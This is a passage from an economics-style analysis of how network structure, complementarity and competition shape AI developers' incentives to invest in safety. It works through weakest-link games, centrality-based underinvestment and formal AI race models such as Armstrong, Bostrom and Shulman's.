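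Free-riding also weakens a rule that applies to only one developer. If all five each contribute a third of a unit of effort and a regulator makes one of them contribute a full unit, its two neighbours stop contributing. The remaining two have each lost a neighbour's contribution, so they raise their combined effort to one unit. The regulated developer adds 0.67 units, but the total rises by only 0.33.

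The same safety technology can lead a developer to spend either more or less when its partner is careless. *Coordination in Network Security Games* discusses a formula from Gordon and Loeb, two economists of information security. In its simplest version, spending x on a system lowers its probability of a breach from v to v^(x+1). If a breach costs $10 million and x is in millions of dollars, the best amount to spend is about $1.1 million when v is 0.3 and $2.6 million when v is 0.7. When v is 0.9, the best amount is zero, because protection costs more than it saves. So if a careless partner raises a developer's vulnerability from 0.3 to 0.7, the developer spends more, as it would under substitutes, but if the partner raises it from 0.7 to 0.9, the developer stops spending, as it would under complements.

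### The sum, the weakest link and the best effort

Whether investments are complements also depends on how individual efforts combine into joint safety. Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 paper *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* compared three cases, in which joint safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the lowest effort or on the highest. In his weakest-link example, the residents of an island each build the sea wall along their own stretch of coast, and the lowest section of wall determines whether the island floods. In his best-effort example, missile batteries defend a city, and one accurate shot is enough.

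Take three developers who do 2, 3 and 6 units of safety work.

| Rule | Joint safety | One more unit from the developer doing 2 | One more unit from the developer doing 3 | One more unit from the developer doing 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Weakest link | 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best effort | 6 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Under the weakest-link rule, investments are complements. If one developer does 3 units of safety work and another does 2, extra work by the first adds nothing until the second catches up. Under the best-effort rule, investments are substitutes, because a developer's work adds nothing once another has done more. They are also substitutes under the sum rule if each extra unit of joint safety is worth less than the one before. Varian applied the three rules to computer systems. In his best-effort and total-effort (sum) cases, the agent with the highest ratio of benefit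 to cost does all the work. In his weakest-link case, the agent with the lowest ratio determines the reliability of the whole system.

Ordinary product errors are probably closest to the sum. If five companies each look for faults in a code library they all use, every fault one of them reports makes the others safer, though they will increasingly find the same faults. Deliberate misuse looks more like the weakest link. If four companies' models refuse to help someone with a weapon, that does little good when the fifth company has a capable model that complies. Safety research can resemble best effort, because a method one company publishes can protect everyone.

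These matches are all open to dispute. Refusals by four companies still slow an attacker down, and if the fifth company's model is much less capable, its carelessness matters less than the weakest-link rule implies. A published method protects only the companies that adopt it, so research may be a best-effort problem while adoption is a sum or weakest-link problem. The stakes are higher when an AI system escapes its developer's control. Safety then depends on the least careful developer if one such system could do irreversible damage, but more on the strongest defender if other companies' systems could contain it. Choosing a rule therefore partly means predicting whether attack or defence will have the advantage, and people who disagree about that will also disagree about which game developers are playing.

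### Five developers and a weakest link

In a simple weakest-link game, five developers each decide whether to invest in safety. Investing costs 4. Each developer gains 10 if all five invest and nothing otherwise.

If the other four invest, the fifth gets 6 by investing and 0 by refusing, so it invests. If any of the other four refuses, the fifth would lose 4 by investing, so it refuses too. There are therefore two equilibria in which each developer makes a definite choice. Either all five invest, for a total payoff of 30, or none do, for a total of 0. The first is also the social optimum, so the price of stability is 1. The price of anarchy is 30 divided by 0, so it has no upper bound.

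Which equilibrium results depends on what developers expect one another to do. Investing is worthwhile for a developer only if it sees at least a 40% chance that all four others will invest, because 0.4 × 10 = 4. If their decisions are independent, it needs to be about 80% sure of each one, since 0.8 to the fourth power is about 0.41. With ten developers the figure is about 90%, and with fifty it is about 98%. So as the industry grows, moderate trust in each company may not be enough, even if investing is no more expensive. Less confidence in each company is needed if their decisions are linked. For example, if all four will invest if and only if a particular standard takes effect, 40% confidence that it will is sufficient.

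Models of AI competition can also have two equilibria. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), universal safety and universal recklessness are both stable when the maximum risk of disaster is between about 52% and 92%.

### The highest and lowest equilibria

Economists call games with complements supermodular. Donald Topkis developed the general theory of these games, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts extended it in their 1990 paper *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*. When each developer chooses a single level of investment, the main requirements are that each developer's investment has a limit and that more investment by one developer never lowers another's return to investing more.

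When safety investments are complements, the game always has a highest equilibrium, in which every developer invests at least as much as in any other equilibrium, and a lowest one, in which every developer invests no more than in any other. Suppose every developer starts at the maximum investment and repeatedly switches to its best choice given the others' investments, taking the largest if several are equally good. In the first round, no developer can invest more, so each keeps its investment the same or cuts it. Cuts by some developers never make the others want to invest more, so investments can't rise in later rounds either, and they eventually settle at an equilibrium. This is the highest equilibrium because investments can't fall below any equilibrium. As long as the others invest at least their equilibrium amounts, each developer wants to invest at least its own. Starting from zero,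 the same process leads up to the lowest equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts showed that many kinds of learning eventually lead to investments between the two.

If spillovers are positive, the equilibrium with the highest investment is also the best one for every developer. If the others moved from any lower equilibrium to the highest one, a developer that kept its lower investment would be at least as well off as before. Its investment in the highest equilibrium is its best response to the others' investments, so it is at least as well off choosing that as keeping the lower one.

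But the best equilibrium can still fall short of the social optimum. The five-developer ring has only one equilibrium, and investment there is 25% below the optimum. This is an externality failure, because each developer judges the others correctly but ignores how its own work benefits its neighbours. In the weakest-link game, the failure is miscoordination. Developers who don't invest are responding correctly to pessimistic expectations, but all of them would be better off with more optimistic expectations.

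The two failures need different remedies. If the developers in the weakest-link game all believed an announcement that everyone would invest, they would invest and have no reason to stop. A promise by the developers in the ring to invest 1.67 units each would not be enough, because each would gain by breaking it.

A weakest-link game can have an externality failure too. If one of the five developers has a cost of 12 instead of 4, investment by all five would still produce benefits of 50 at a total cost of 28, but that developer would pay 12 for a gain of 10. It won't invest even if it expects all the others to, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to invest.

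### Both failures in one network

In one example from computer security, the failures occur together. *Coordination in Network Security Games* models owners of networked computers who choose whether to buy protection, as in Lelarge and Bolot's model, but here weak protection also lowers the chance of catching an infection from a neighbour. An owner buys protection if its price is less than the reduction in the owner's risk multiplied by the loss from an infection.

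In one of the paper's examples, each machine has ten neighbours on average. An infected machine infects an unprotected neighbour with probability 0.5 and a protected one with probability 0.1. Unprotected machines also have a 1% chance of direct infection. For a very large network, the paper's formulas give the following risks.

| Share of machines with protection | Risk if unprotected | Risk if protected | Reduction from protection |
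|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 63% | 36 points |
| 50% | 98% | 53% | 45 points |
| 80% | 92% | 39% | 53 points |
| 96% | 63% | 18% | 45 points |
| 100% | 1% | 0% | 1 point |

Protection does relatively little good when nobody else has it, because a protected machine surrounded by infected ones will probably catch the infection anyway. Each owner benefits more from protection as more owners buy it, so their decisions are complements. When nearly all owners have protection, their decisions become substitutes, because there is hardly any infection left to catch.

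When protection is priced at 45% of the loss from an infection, there are three equilibria, in which either nobody buys protection, about half of owners do, or about 96% do. The middle one is unstable because a few extra buyers would make protection worth buying for others too. If nobody buys protection, the average owner's cost is 99% of the loss from an infection. If about 96% do, protection and infections together cost the average owner about 63% of that loss. The optimum is for every owner to buy protection, at a cost of 45%.

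The price of anarchy is therefore about 2.2 and the price of stability about 1.4. Moving from the worst equilibrium to the best would reduce costs by more than a third, which is the part of the loss caused by miscoordination. The rest comes from an externality, because the last 4% of owners save money by going without protection even though this leaves about a fifth of all machines infected.

The paper attributes a "very high price of anarchy" to aligned incentives of this kind but doesn't calculate one. In this illustration the ratio can't exceed about 2.7, because once the price of protection falls below 36% of the loss, an owner will buy it even when nobody else does, and the equilibrium without any protection disappears. A much larger ratio, such as the nearly 7 in Lelarge and Bolot's example, requires protection that is very cheap compared with the loss but still not worth buying when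 nobody else does. The paper also proves that a planner would choose at least as much protection as any equilibrium provides, whether the incentive to buy rises or falls with the number of buyers, so aligned incentives don't remove the externality.

### What people do in weakest-link games

The theory of supermodular games doesn't predict which equilibrium people will reach. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested this with students in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). In groups of 14 to 16, each player repeatedly chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times the player's own number.

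If everyone chose 7, each player earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, whichever number it is. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

Just under a third of players chose 7 in the first round. Within a few rounds the lowest choice in every group was 1, and by the tenth round about 70% chose 1. When the experimenters stopped charging for high numbers, almost everyone moved to 7, but choices fell sharply again once the charge returned. Pairs who stayed together for several rounds did much better, and most settled on 7.

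Expected payoffs help to explain the effect of group size. Raising a choice by one costs 10 cents and earns 20 cents if everyone else chooses at least that high a number, so it is profitable on average when the probability of that is above one half. In a pair, a player needs to be more than 50% sure that the other person will choose that high, while in a group of 15, a player who regards the others' choices as independent needs to be about 95% sure of each of the other 14.

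Later experiments found several ways to improve coordination. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), Roberto Weber started with pairs and slowly added players who had seen the group's history. Some groups still chose high numbers after growing to 12 members, but groups that started at that size did not. In *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006), Jordi Brandts and David Cooper raised the reward for coordination in groups that had already failed to coordinate. Effort increased, large raises worked no better than small ones, and later cutting the reward had little effect. In *The Effects of Costless Pre-Play Communication* (2007), Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann found that letting players send non-binding messages before choosing also made high choices more common.

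The leading AI developers are few, deal with one another repeatedly and can talk, all of which made coordination easier in the laboratory. But the students in the experiments knew everyone's payoffs and learned the lowest choice after each round. An AI developer can't easily observe how much testing its rivals do, and it may profit if they fail. The experiments are good evidence that people can fail to choose the outcome that is best for everyone, but weaker evidence about how often AI companies would end up at the low equilibrium.

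### Does AI safety work gain value as more developers take part?

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper on the governance of AI agents, states that safety investments become more valuable as participation grows. It cites *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) for this claim and describes that paper as providing a formal justification for building safety into shared infrastructure. Young does make the claim, but the model behind it is about sharing information, and its players do not choose how much to invest in safety.

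The players in Young's model are companies and states trying to build artificial general intelligence. In each period, they decide how much computing power to devote to development, whether to share information, and whether to cooperate or defect. Shared information goes into a common pool, K. Every player receives μK from the pool, and a player who shares receives an extra φK. Both μ and φ are positive constants, and Young suggests a φ of about 0.1.

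The extra term creates complementarity. When one developer shares, the pool grows, and each unit added to it raises the later reward for sharing by φ. The term μK doesn't do this, because sharers and non-sharers both receive it, which makes it a pure spillover like θ in the earlier model. Young attributes the complementarity to both terms, and gives an intuitive argument rather than a formal proof.

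Young's payoff formula also subtracts nothing for sharing. Sharing speeds up a developer's own progress, enlarges the pool and earns the bonus, so a developer does best by sharing regardless of what the others do. Complementarity therefore changes how much developers gain without affecting their choices, and the model can't produce the low equilibrium that makes complements a concern.

Young's theorem about cooperation relies on a different mechanism, the threat of future punishment in a repeated game. It gives conditions under which all players cooperate and share in every period. The proof is a sketch. It applies a result for games in which every player can see what the others did, but the model assumes that an audit detects only 80% of defections. The payoff formula also omits the choice to cooperate or defect, so the proof has to assume the gains from defecting separately.

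Safety work could still become more valuable as more developers take part. Suppose that joining a scheme for reporting AI accidents lowers a developer's payoff by 4, but that each member receives 1 for every member, including itself. A developer then loses 3 by joining alone and comes out 1 ahead by joining four others, so with five developers, universal membership and no membership are both equilibria. Unlike in the weakest-link game, the scheme doesn't need everyone, since a developer breaks even by joining only three others.

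This depends on non-members getting nothing from the scheme. If they received half as much as members do, a developer facing four members would get 2 by staying out and 5 by joining, before costs. The difference of 3 is less than the cost of 4, so it would stay out. It would also stay out if there were fewer members, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to join, although all five would be better off if everybody did. *Coordination in Network Security Games* also distinguishes between benefits that reach those who haven't invested and those who have. Investment by some developers encourages others to invest only if it helps investors more than it helps everyone else.

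Young's proposed consortium would restrict benefits in this way. Its core members would get immediate access to one another's models, and violators would lose that access. Withholding safety knowledge, however, would make developers outside the scheme more likely to have accidents, which could harm the members too.

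## How does the shape of the network decide who underinvests, and by how much?

In the ring of five developers, everyone has two neighbours, so everyone falls short by the same 25%. Real industries are less even, with a few companies that many others rely on. To see what this changes, we can keep b = 1 and δ = 0.1 and rearrange the five developers as a star. The central developer has a two-way link of strength 1 to each of the other four, which have no links to one another.

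At equilibrium, the centre invests 1 plus 0.4 times what an outer developer invests, and each outer developer invests 1 plus 0.1 times what the centre invests. The centre therefore invests 1.46 and each outer developer invests 1.15. At the social optimum, the multipliers double to 0.8 and 0.2, so the centre invests 2.14 and each outer developer invests 1.43. The centre invests the most in both cases, but it also has the largest shortfall, at 0.68 compared with 0.28 for each outer developer.

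| Network | Developer | Equilibrium | Optimum | Shortfall | Spectral radius | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | End | 1.12 | 1.32 | 15% | 1.73 | 1.044 |
| Chain | Second from end | 1.24 | 1.59 | 22% | 1.73 | 1.044 |
| Chain | Middle | 1.25 | 1.64 | 24% | 1.73 | 1.044 |
| Ring | Each | 1.25 | 1.67 | 25% | 2 | 1.067 |
| Star | Centre | 1.46 | 2.14 | 32% | 2 | 1.065 |
| Star | Outer | 1.15 | 1.43 | 20% | 2 | 1.065 |
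| Complete | Each | 1.67 | 5 | 67% | 4 | 1.8 |

The chain and the star both have four links, but the star loses about 50% more welfare. Running all the links through one developer raises the spectral radius, because effects that reach the centre go directly back out to every outer developer. The star has the same spectral radius as the ring, which has five links. Its price of anarchy is slightly lower than the ring's because Golub's worst case requires the centre to gain twice as much from its own safety work as an outer developer does, and here all developers gain the same amount.

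The spectral radius of a star is only the square root of the number of outer developers, so a star needs 16 of them to reach a spectral radius of 4. A complete network, where every developer is linked to every other, reaches 4 with five developers in total. The price of anarchy in the star with 16 outer developers is about 1.76, close to the 1.8 of the five-developer complete network.

The centre also has the least reason to fix the problem. Moving the five-developer star from equilibrium to optimum raises the total payoff by 0.24, of which the centre gets less than 0.01 and each outer developer gets nearly 0.06. Yet the centre has to add 0.68 units of safety work, more than twice as much as any outer developer.

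### Centrality and the gap

Both the equilibrium and the optimum in these examples are Katz-Bonacich centralities, which *Distributions of Centrality on Networks* (2017) describes as counts of discounted walks. A walk is any sequence of steps along links, and it may double back. Each step multiplies a walk's weight by δ in the equilibrium and by 2δ in the optimum.

So a one-step walk counts for 0.1 in the equilibrium and 0.2 in the optimum, a two-step walk for 0.01 and 0.04, and a three-step walk for 0.001 and 0.008. Each walk adds the difference between its two values to the investment gap, so a one-step walk adds 0.1, a two-step walk adds 0.03, and a three-step walk adds 0.007.

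| Steps | Walks from the star's centre | Contribution to its gap | Walks from an outer developer | Contribution to its gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.12 | 4 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.11 | 4 | 0.03 |
| 4 or more | | 0.05 | | 0.03 |
| Total | | 0.68 | | 0.28 |

More than half of the centre's gap comes from its direct links. An outer developer's gap comes more from two-step walks, which go through the centre, than from its single direct link.

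In the complete network, the number of walks quadruples with each step, and walks of four or more steps make up about 60% of the gap. This is a reason to distrust the optimum of 5, which depends on safety work at one company continuing to make other companies' safety work more valuable through long chains of responses, with no loss beyond the fixed discount. The effect of direct links is more believable, and it alone would put each developer's gap at 0.4.

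### When dependence runs one way

A model provider's customers rely on it far more than it relies on them, so the symmetric star describes this relationship poorly. Suppose instead that four companies depend on one provider with strength 1, and the provider depends on no other company.

The provider now does 1 unit of safety work, because nobody else's work affects its return. Each customer does 1.10. At the optimum the provider would do 1.46 and each customer 1.15, so the provider falls 31% short and the customers 4%.

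Even the 4% comes from the provider. The customers respond to its safety work as they should, and if it moved to 1.46, they would move to 1.15 on their own. But this would lower the provider's payoff by 0.11 while raising the four customers' combined payoff by 0.21. In Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain, the provider may likewise underinvest because its customers' fees don't fully compensate it for the benefits of its safety work.

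If the arrows are reversed, so that one company depends on four suppliers, the optimum stays the same but the equilibrium changes. The optimum is still 1.46 units for the company in the middle and 1.15 for each of the others. In equilibrium, the company in the middle does 1.40 units, only 4% too little, and each supplier does 1 unit, 13% too little. The total loss is 0.04, compared with 0.10 when four companies depended on one provider. How much a company underinvests is determined much more by who depends on it than by whom it depends on, and the total loss is greater when the others all depend on a single company.

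If δ is small, a company's investment gap is roughly δ times the sum of its column in the dependence network G. The model maker, app maker and agent operator described earlier have column sums of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, so with δ = 0.1 their gaps should be about 0.09, 0.05 and 0.03. Solving the full equations gives 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04.

The spectral radius does not capture this in the one-way star. It is zero there, as in the earlier one-way example, but the price of anarchy is about 1.03. A regulator trying to find where safety work is most lacking would do better to count each company's dependents, weighted by how heavily they rely on it, than to calculate one number for the industry.

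### Contagion without complementarity

Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion about financial firms in their 2026 monograph on agentic AI and financial stability. In their model, an attacker or a fault can compromise a firm directly, and the compromise can then spread to firms that depend on it. With the dependence network written as before, and each g_ij either 0 or 1, the risk to firm i is

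Λ_i = λ₀(1 − x_i) + t Σ_j g_ij Λ_j

Here λ₀ is the direct risk to a firm that takes no precautions, x_i is the share of that risk that firm i prevents, and t is the strength of contagion. Preventing a share x_i costs κx_i²/2, and the firm's expected loss is w times its risk. The contagion must die out, which requires tρ < 1.

Let m_ji be the amount by which one unit of direct risk at firm i raises the risk at firm j, over every route through the network. In mathematical terms, it is an entry of the matrix (I − tG)⁻¹. The two solutions are

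equilibrium: x_i = (wλ₀/κ) m_ii

optimum: x_i = (wλ₀/κ) Σ_j m_ji

with anything above 1 cut back to 1. The sum in the second formula is firm i's Katz centrality, which counts all the routes by which its failures reach other firms as well as itself. The term m_ii in the first formula covers only the direct risk to firm i and whatever contagion loops back to it. When neither solution hits the limit of 1, the gap is therefore

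(wλ₀/κ) Σ_{j≠i} m_ji

which is the firm's reach to everyone else. If four firms depend on one provider and t = 0.1, the provider's m_ii is 1 and its centrality is 1.4, so the optimum is 40% above the equilibrium. The four dependent firms have no gap at all, because nobody depends on them.

In this model a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what other firms do, because in the formula for risk, prevention reduces only the direct risk and does not stop infections that arrive from neighbours. The theorem therefore demonstrates spillovers without complementarity, and it is not evidence that safety investments reinforce one another. Nagaraj and Lee themselves point out that persuading firms to expect more of one another would achieve nothing, since there is no better equilibrium to move to.

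They also claim that only cutting the links or mandating a minimum level of prevention can close the gap. That seems too strong, because a firm paid for each unit of risk it removed elsewhere would also choose the optimal level of prevention.

Their simulation uses a directed network of 200 firms, each linked to six others on average, with t = 0.12, λ₀ = 0.25, w = 1 and κ = 2. The average firm's reach to others is 2.47. Direct links account for only 0.72 of this, so more than two-thirds of the average gap comes from firms further down the chain, which a firm may not know about. Requiring every firm to invest at least its own optimal amount cuts expected harm by 39.1%.

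Nagaraj and Lee say that all the parameters are illustrative, and different ones would change the 39.1% figure, which also leaves out the cost of the extra prevention. With these parameters, the average firm would go from preventing about 13% of its direct risk to preventing about 44%, and since costs rise with the square of prevention, it would pay more than ten times as much. Under the mandate, each firm's minimum depends on its centrality, so whoever sets the minimums needs a map of the network.

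*Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* assumes that protection also stops infections that arrive from neighbours, so firms do respond to one another. A firm with more links expects more attacks and invests more. But if its neighbours gain links while its own number stays the same, they invest more, and it faces fewer attacks and cuts its own investment. This free-riding is characteristic of substitutes, whereas in the standard game more links between developers make all of them invest more. In the paper's numerical examples, where firms have up to 20 links, the price of anarchy is still higher in denser networks, so the conclusion that dense networks waste more doesn't seem to depend on complementarity.

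### When the attacker chooses

So far, we have assumed that accidents and attacks strike developers regardless of how well protected they are. If an attacker instead looks for an easy target, one developer's protection can make its neighbours less safe.

*Protecting shared information in networks* analyses both cases in one model. Each of n organisations owns a confidential document and passes documents along each of its links with probability p. An attacker then strikes one organisation and, if the attack succeeds, takes every document stored there. Organisation i chooses its probability q_i of stopping an attack, at a cost of αq_i²/2, and cares only about its own document. When the attacker strikes at random, every organisation invests too little. A strategic attacker observes how well protected each organisation is before choosing where to aim, but more precise aim costs it more, in proportion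 to a parameter ω.

If five organisations share nothing, α and ω both equal 1, and all have the same protection, each has a 20% chance of being the target. If one raises its protection by 0.1, its chance drops to 12% and everyone else's rises to 22%. Each therefore has a good reason to invest, but when all five raise their protection equally, each is back at 20%. They end up stopping 56% of attacks each, when 20% would be best for the group once costs are included. The externality has changed sign because each organisation's investment partly diverts attacks to the others, which is worth nothing to the group.

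Sharing weakens this motive in two ways. An organisation gains less from sending the attacker next door if next door has a copy of its document. And its own protection now does the others some good, because it stores their documents as well. The more widely documents spread, the more the ordinary positive spillover dominates. For networks in which every position looks alike, the paper derives formulas for the equilibrium and the optimum, and with five organisations they give these probabilities of stopping an attack:

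| Chance of sharing along a link | Ring: equilibrium | Ring: optimum | Complete: equilibrium | Complete: optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

At a sharing probability of 0.4, developers in a ring overinvest and developers in a complete network underinvest, even though the attacker and the costs are the same. Developers switch from overinvesting to underinvesting when the probability rises above about 0.57 in the ring and about 0.31 in the complete network.

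The contrast is starker in very large networks. Each member of a large ring has almost no chance of being the target, so the optimum falls towards zero, but fear of becoming the easiest target keeps investment high. With a sharing probability of one half, each member still stops 75% of attacks. In a large complete network, nearly everyone holds nearly every document, so members gain nothing by diverting attacks to one another, and equilibrium investment falls towards zero while the optimum approaches full protection. A successful attack also does the most harm in these dense networks, where members underinvest.

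Earlier models of strategic attack had also produced overinvestment, and the paper notes that Bachrach and colleagues even recommended a tax on security on the basis of one such model. That advice would be dangerous in a dense network, and it would be hard to justify for AI without knowing who bears the harm. Someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack can try several companies' models and use whichever complies. A developer that tightens its safeguards may therefore shift the misuse to a rival, and developers as a group might spend more on safeguards than is in their interest. But the victims are mostly members of the public, whose losses aren't counted in the paper's model. Attackers look for weakly protected targets and accidents don't, so a single developer could conceivably overinvest in keeping intruders out and underinvest in testing.

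Attackers may also prefer the most valuable target to the weakest one. Nagaraj and Lee model an attacker who can strike either one AI agent or the base model that many agents share. The base model is better defended, but the damage from attacking it grows with the number of agents that run on it. In their illustration, an attacker who fears retaliation attacks the base model once it supports 36 agents, while one who hardly cares about retaliation does so at five. More protection at the centre then diverts some attackers to the edges, where each attack does less harm. This diversion benefits the group, so the centre could again invest too little.

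### Races on uneven networks

So far, the network's links have represented dependence. They can also represent rivalry, in which case a well-connected company has many competitors. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) simulated AI races on such networks in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. In their evolutionary model, developers tend to copy neighbours who are doing better rather than work out their own best response.

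Each developer is either always safe or always unsafe. Each link in the network is a separate race between two developers for a prize of 10,000, which a safe developer takes 100 rounds to reach. Unsafe developers are faster (by 50% in the main example), but they risk a disaster that wipes out everything they have earned. With a 50% risk of disaster, and ignoring the small sums earned along the way, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

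| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 75 | 37.5 |

A developer earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, though two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones. At this speed advantage, safety is better for the group but loses out to unsafe development in a fully connected population when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%.

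Cimpeanu and colleagues compared a complete network of 100 developers, a square grid of 1,024 in which each had four neighbours, and uneven networks of 1,000 in which most had a few links and a handful had very many. They ran each setting 25 times on each of ten uneven networks, for 10,000 generations. The grid gave almost the same results as the complete network. On the uneven networks, unsafe development was much less common across nearly the whole danger zone, and less common still when a developer's neighbours tended to be linked to one another.

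The most connected developers were the safest in that zone, probably because safe hubs earn more than unsafe ones. A hub's neighbours copy it, so an unsafe hub soon races unsafe rivals and earns 37.5 per race, while a safe hub races safe ones and earns 50. With 40 links, the safe hub makes 2,000 a round and the unsafe one 1,500, and an unsafe developer with two links can't make more than 150. Other developers copy the highest earners, so safe behaviour spreads from the hubs. When the simulation forced the best-connected developers to be safe permanently, many others became safe too. Forcing 10% of a fully connected population to be safe had very little effect on the rest.

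Hubs can also make other developers too cautious. In a race of a million rounds, earnings along the way matter far more than the prize. In most runs of such a race, one permanently safe developer in the best-connected position was enough to make the whole population safe, even when the risk of disaster was so low that faster development would have been better for everyone.

These results are consistent with those for the star, where the centre did more safety work than anyone else but still had the largest shortfall because so many others depended on it. The race model has no such dependence, since a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. The simulations therefore can't show whether a hub does enough for the companies that rely on it.

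Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that unevenness among developers reduces the need for regulation. That conclusion depends heavily on their assumption that a developer with 40 rivals can win 40 separate prizes. When they divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, the uneven networks lost most of their advantage and behaved much like the complete network and the grid. The original version may fit companies that compete in many distinct markets. A few leading AI developers who all compete for the same customers look more like the complete network, where unsafe development spreads.

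## Does competition for the market widen the gap?

Developers in the ring have so far lost nothing to one another by being careful. Suppose that they also compete for customers, and that each unit of safety work shifts r of profit from the developer that does it to the other four, perhaps because the work delays its next product. Developer i's payoff then gains two terms:

−r x_i + (r/4) Σ_{j≠i} x_j

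The first term is what developer i loses to its rivals by being careful, and the second is its share of what they lose. The two terms cancel when summed over all five developers, so the social optimum is still 1.67 units each. But a developer now gets only b − r from the first unit of its own safety work, so with b = 1 the equilibrium changes from 1/0.8 to (1 − r)/0.8.

| r | Equilibrium investment | Compared with the optimum | Welfare lost |
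|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 55% below | 30% |
| 0 | 1.25 | 25% below | 6% |
| −1/3 | 1.67 | equal | none |
| −0.6 | 2.00 | 20% above | 4% |

At r = 0.4, a developer's return falls by 0.4, and complementarity amplifies the fall in investment to 0.5. If safety attracts customers instead, r is negative. At r = −1/3, the profit a developer wins from its rivals by being careful exactly offsets the benefits to its neighbours that it ignores, so the equilibrium equals the optimum. Below that, developers overinvest in safety to take customers from one another.

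The larger the benefits developers ignore, the more customers safety has to attract for them to invest the optimal amount. With the pure spillover θ at 0.5, the optimum was 3.33 units each, and r would have to be −1.67 for developers to reach it. Much of the dispute about whether competition harms AI safety is therefore about the sign and size of r.

### Racing for a prize

If the first developer to finish takes most of the profit and safety work takes time, r is positive. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early formal model of such a race. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. With probability s it succeeds, and otherwise it causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the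 teams' enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than another team's victory. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

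s = μ/(en)

or full safety if this is above 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose s = 0.2 and the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk entirely.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's capability is public. In the public case, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to full safety, so a leader that knows its rival is close behind takes large risks.

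This model assumes that safety can only slow a team down, which makes r positive. It also treats a disaster as no worse than losing the prize, and leaves out harm to anyone outside the teams.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, make the conflict between speed and safety a matter of degree. Developers buy computing power (compute) and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. If it spends X_p on performance and X_s on safety, it produces

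performance p = B X_p^β

safety = A X_s^α p^(−h)

Here A and B are constants, and α and β measure how well each kind of output responds to compute. The exponent h is the size of the "safety tax", meaning how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. A disaster harms every developer, winner or not.

Suppose that α and β are both ½ and that each developer quadruples both kinds of spending. Performance doubles. If h = 2, the higher performance divides safety by four while the extra safety spending doubles it, so safety halves. If h = ½, safety rises by about 41%. Jensen and colleagues computed the equilibria numerically and found the same threshold. When developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if h is above α/β, and less likely if h is below it.

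A race doesn't have to penalise safety, because the safety tax can be negative. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which customers are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe.

Their results also suggest that close races are more dangerous, as in the public version of the earlier model. A modest discount on compute for one developer often lowers safety, but a large enough discount puts that developer so far ahead that it can be careful and still expect to win, and the chance of disaster approaches zero. This result assumes that performance has no value beyond winning. A leader that also earned more from every improvement would have a reason to keep hurrying.

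### Does each extra competitor add to the danger?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes more of them to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

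In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose, for example, that AGI earns its maker 100 if it goes well, costs every firm 100 if it goes badly, and has a 60% chance of going badly. Building it is then worth 40 − 60 = −20, so no firm would want to do it alone. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out still bears the risk and expects −60, while a firm that enters with an even chance of winning expects 20 − 60 = −40. So two firms that each expect the other to race will both race, though both would prefer that neither did.

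In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, and it makes the outcome more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical number. With fewer firms, more resources can make the outcome safer because each firm can spend more on safety as well as speed, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work.

In Polborn's earlier model (2025), by contrast, having at least two competitors creates the danger, but further competitors reduce recklessness. This is presumably because each player's chance of winning shrinks as others join, so the prize justifies less risk. All players end up at the same level of dangerous activity, even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player determines which levels can be equilibria. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar exception. More teams can lower the risk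 when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

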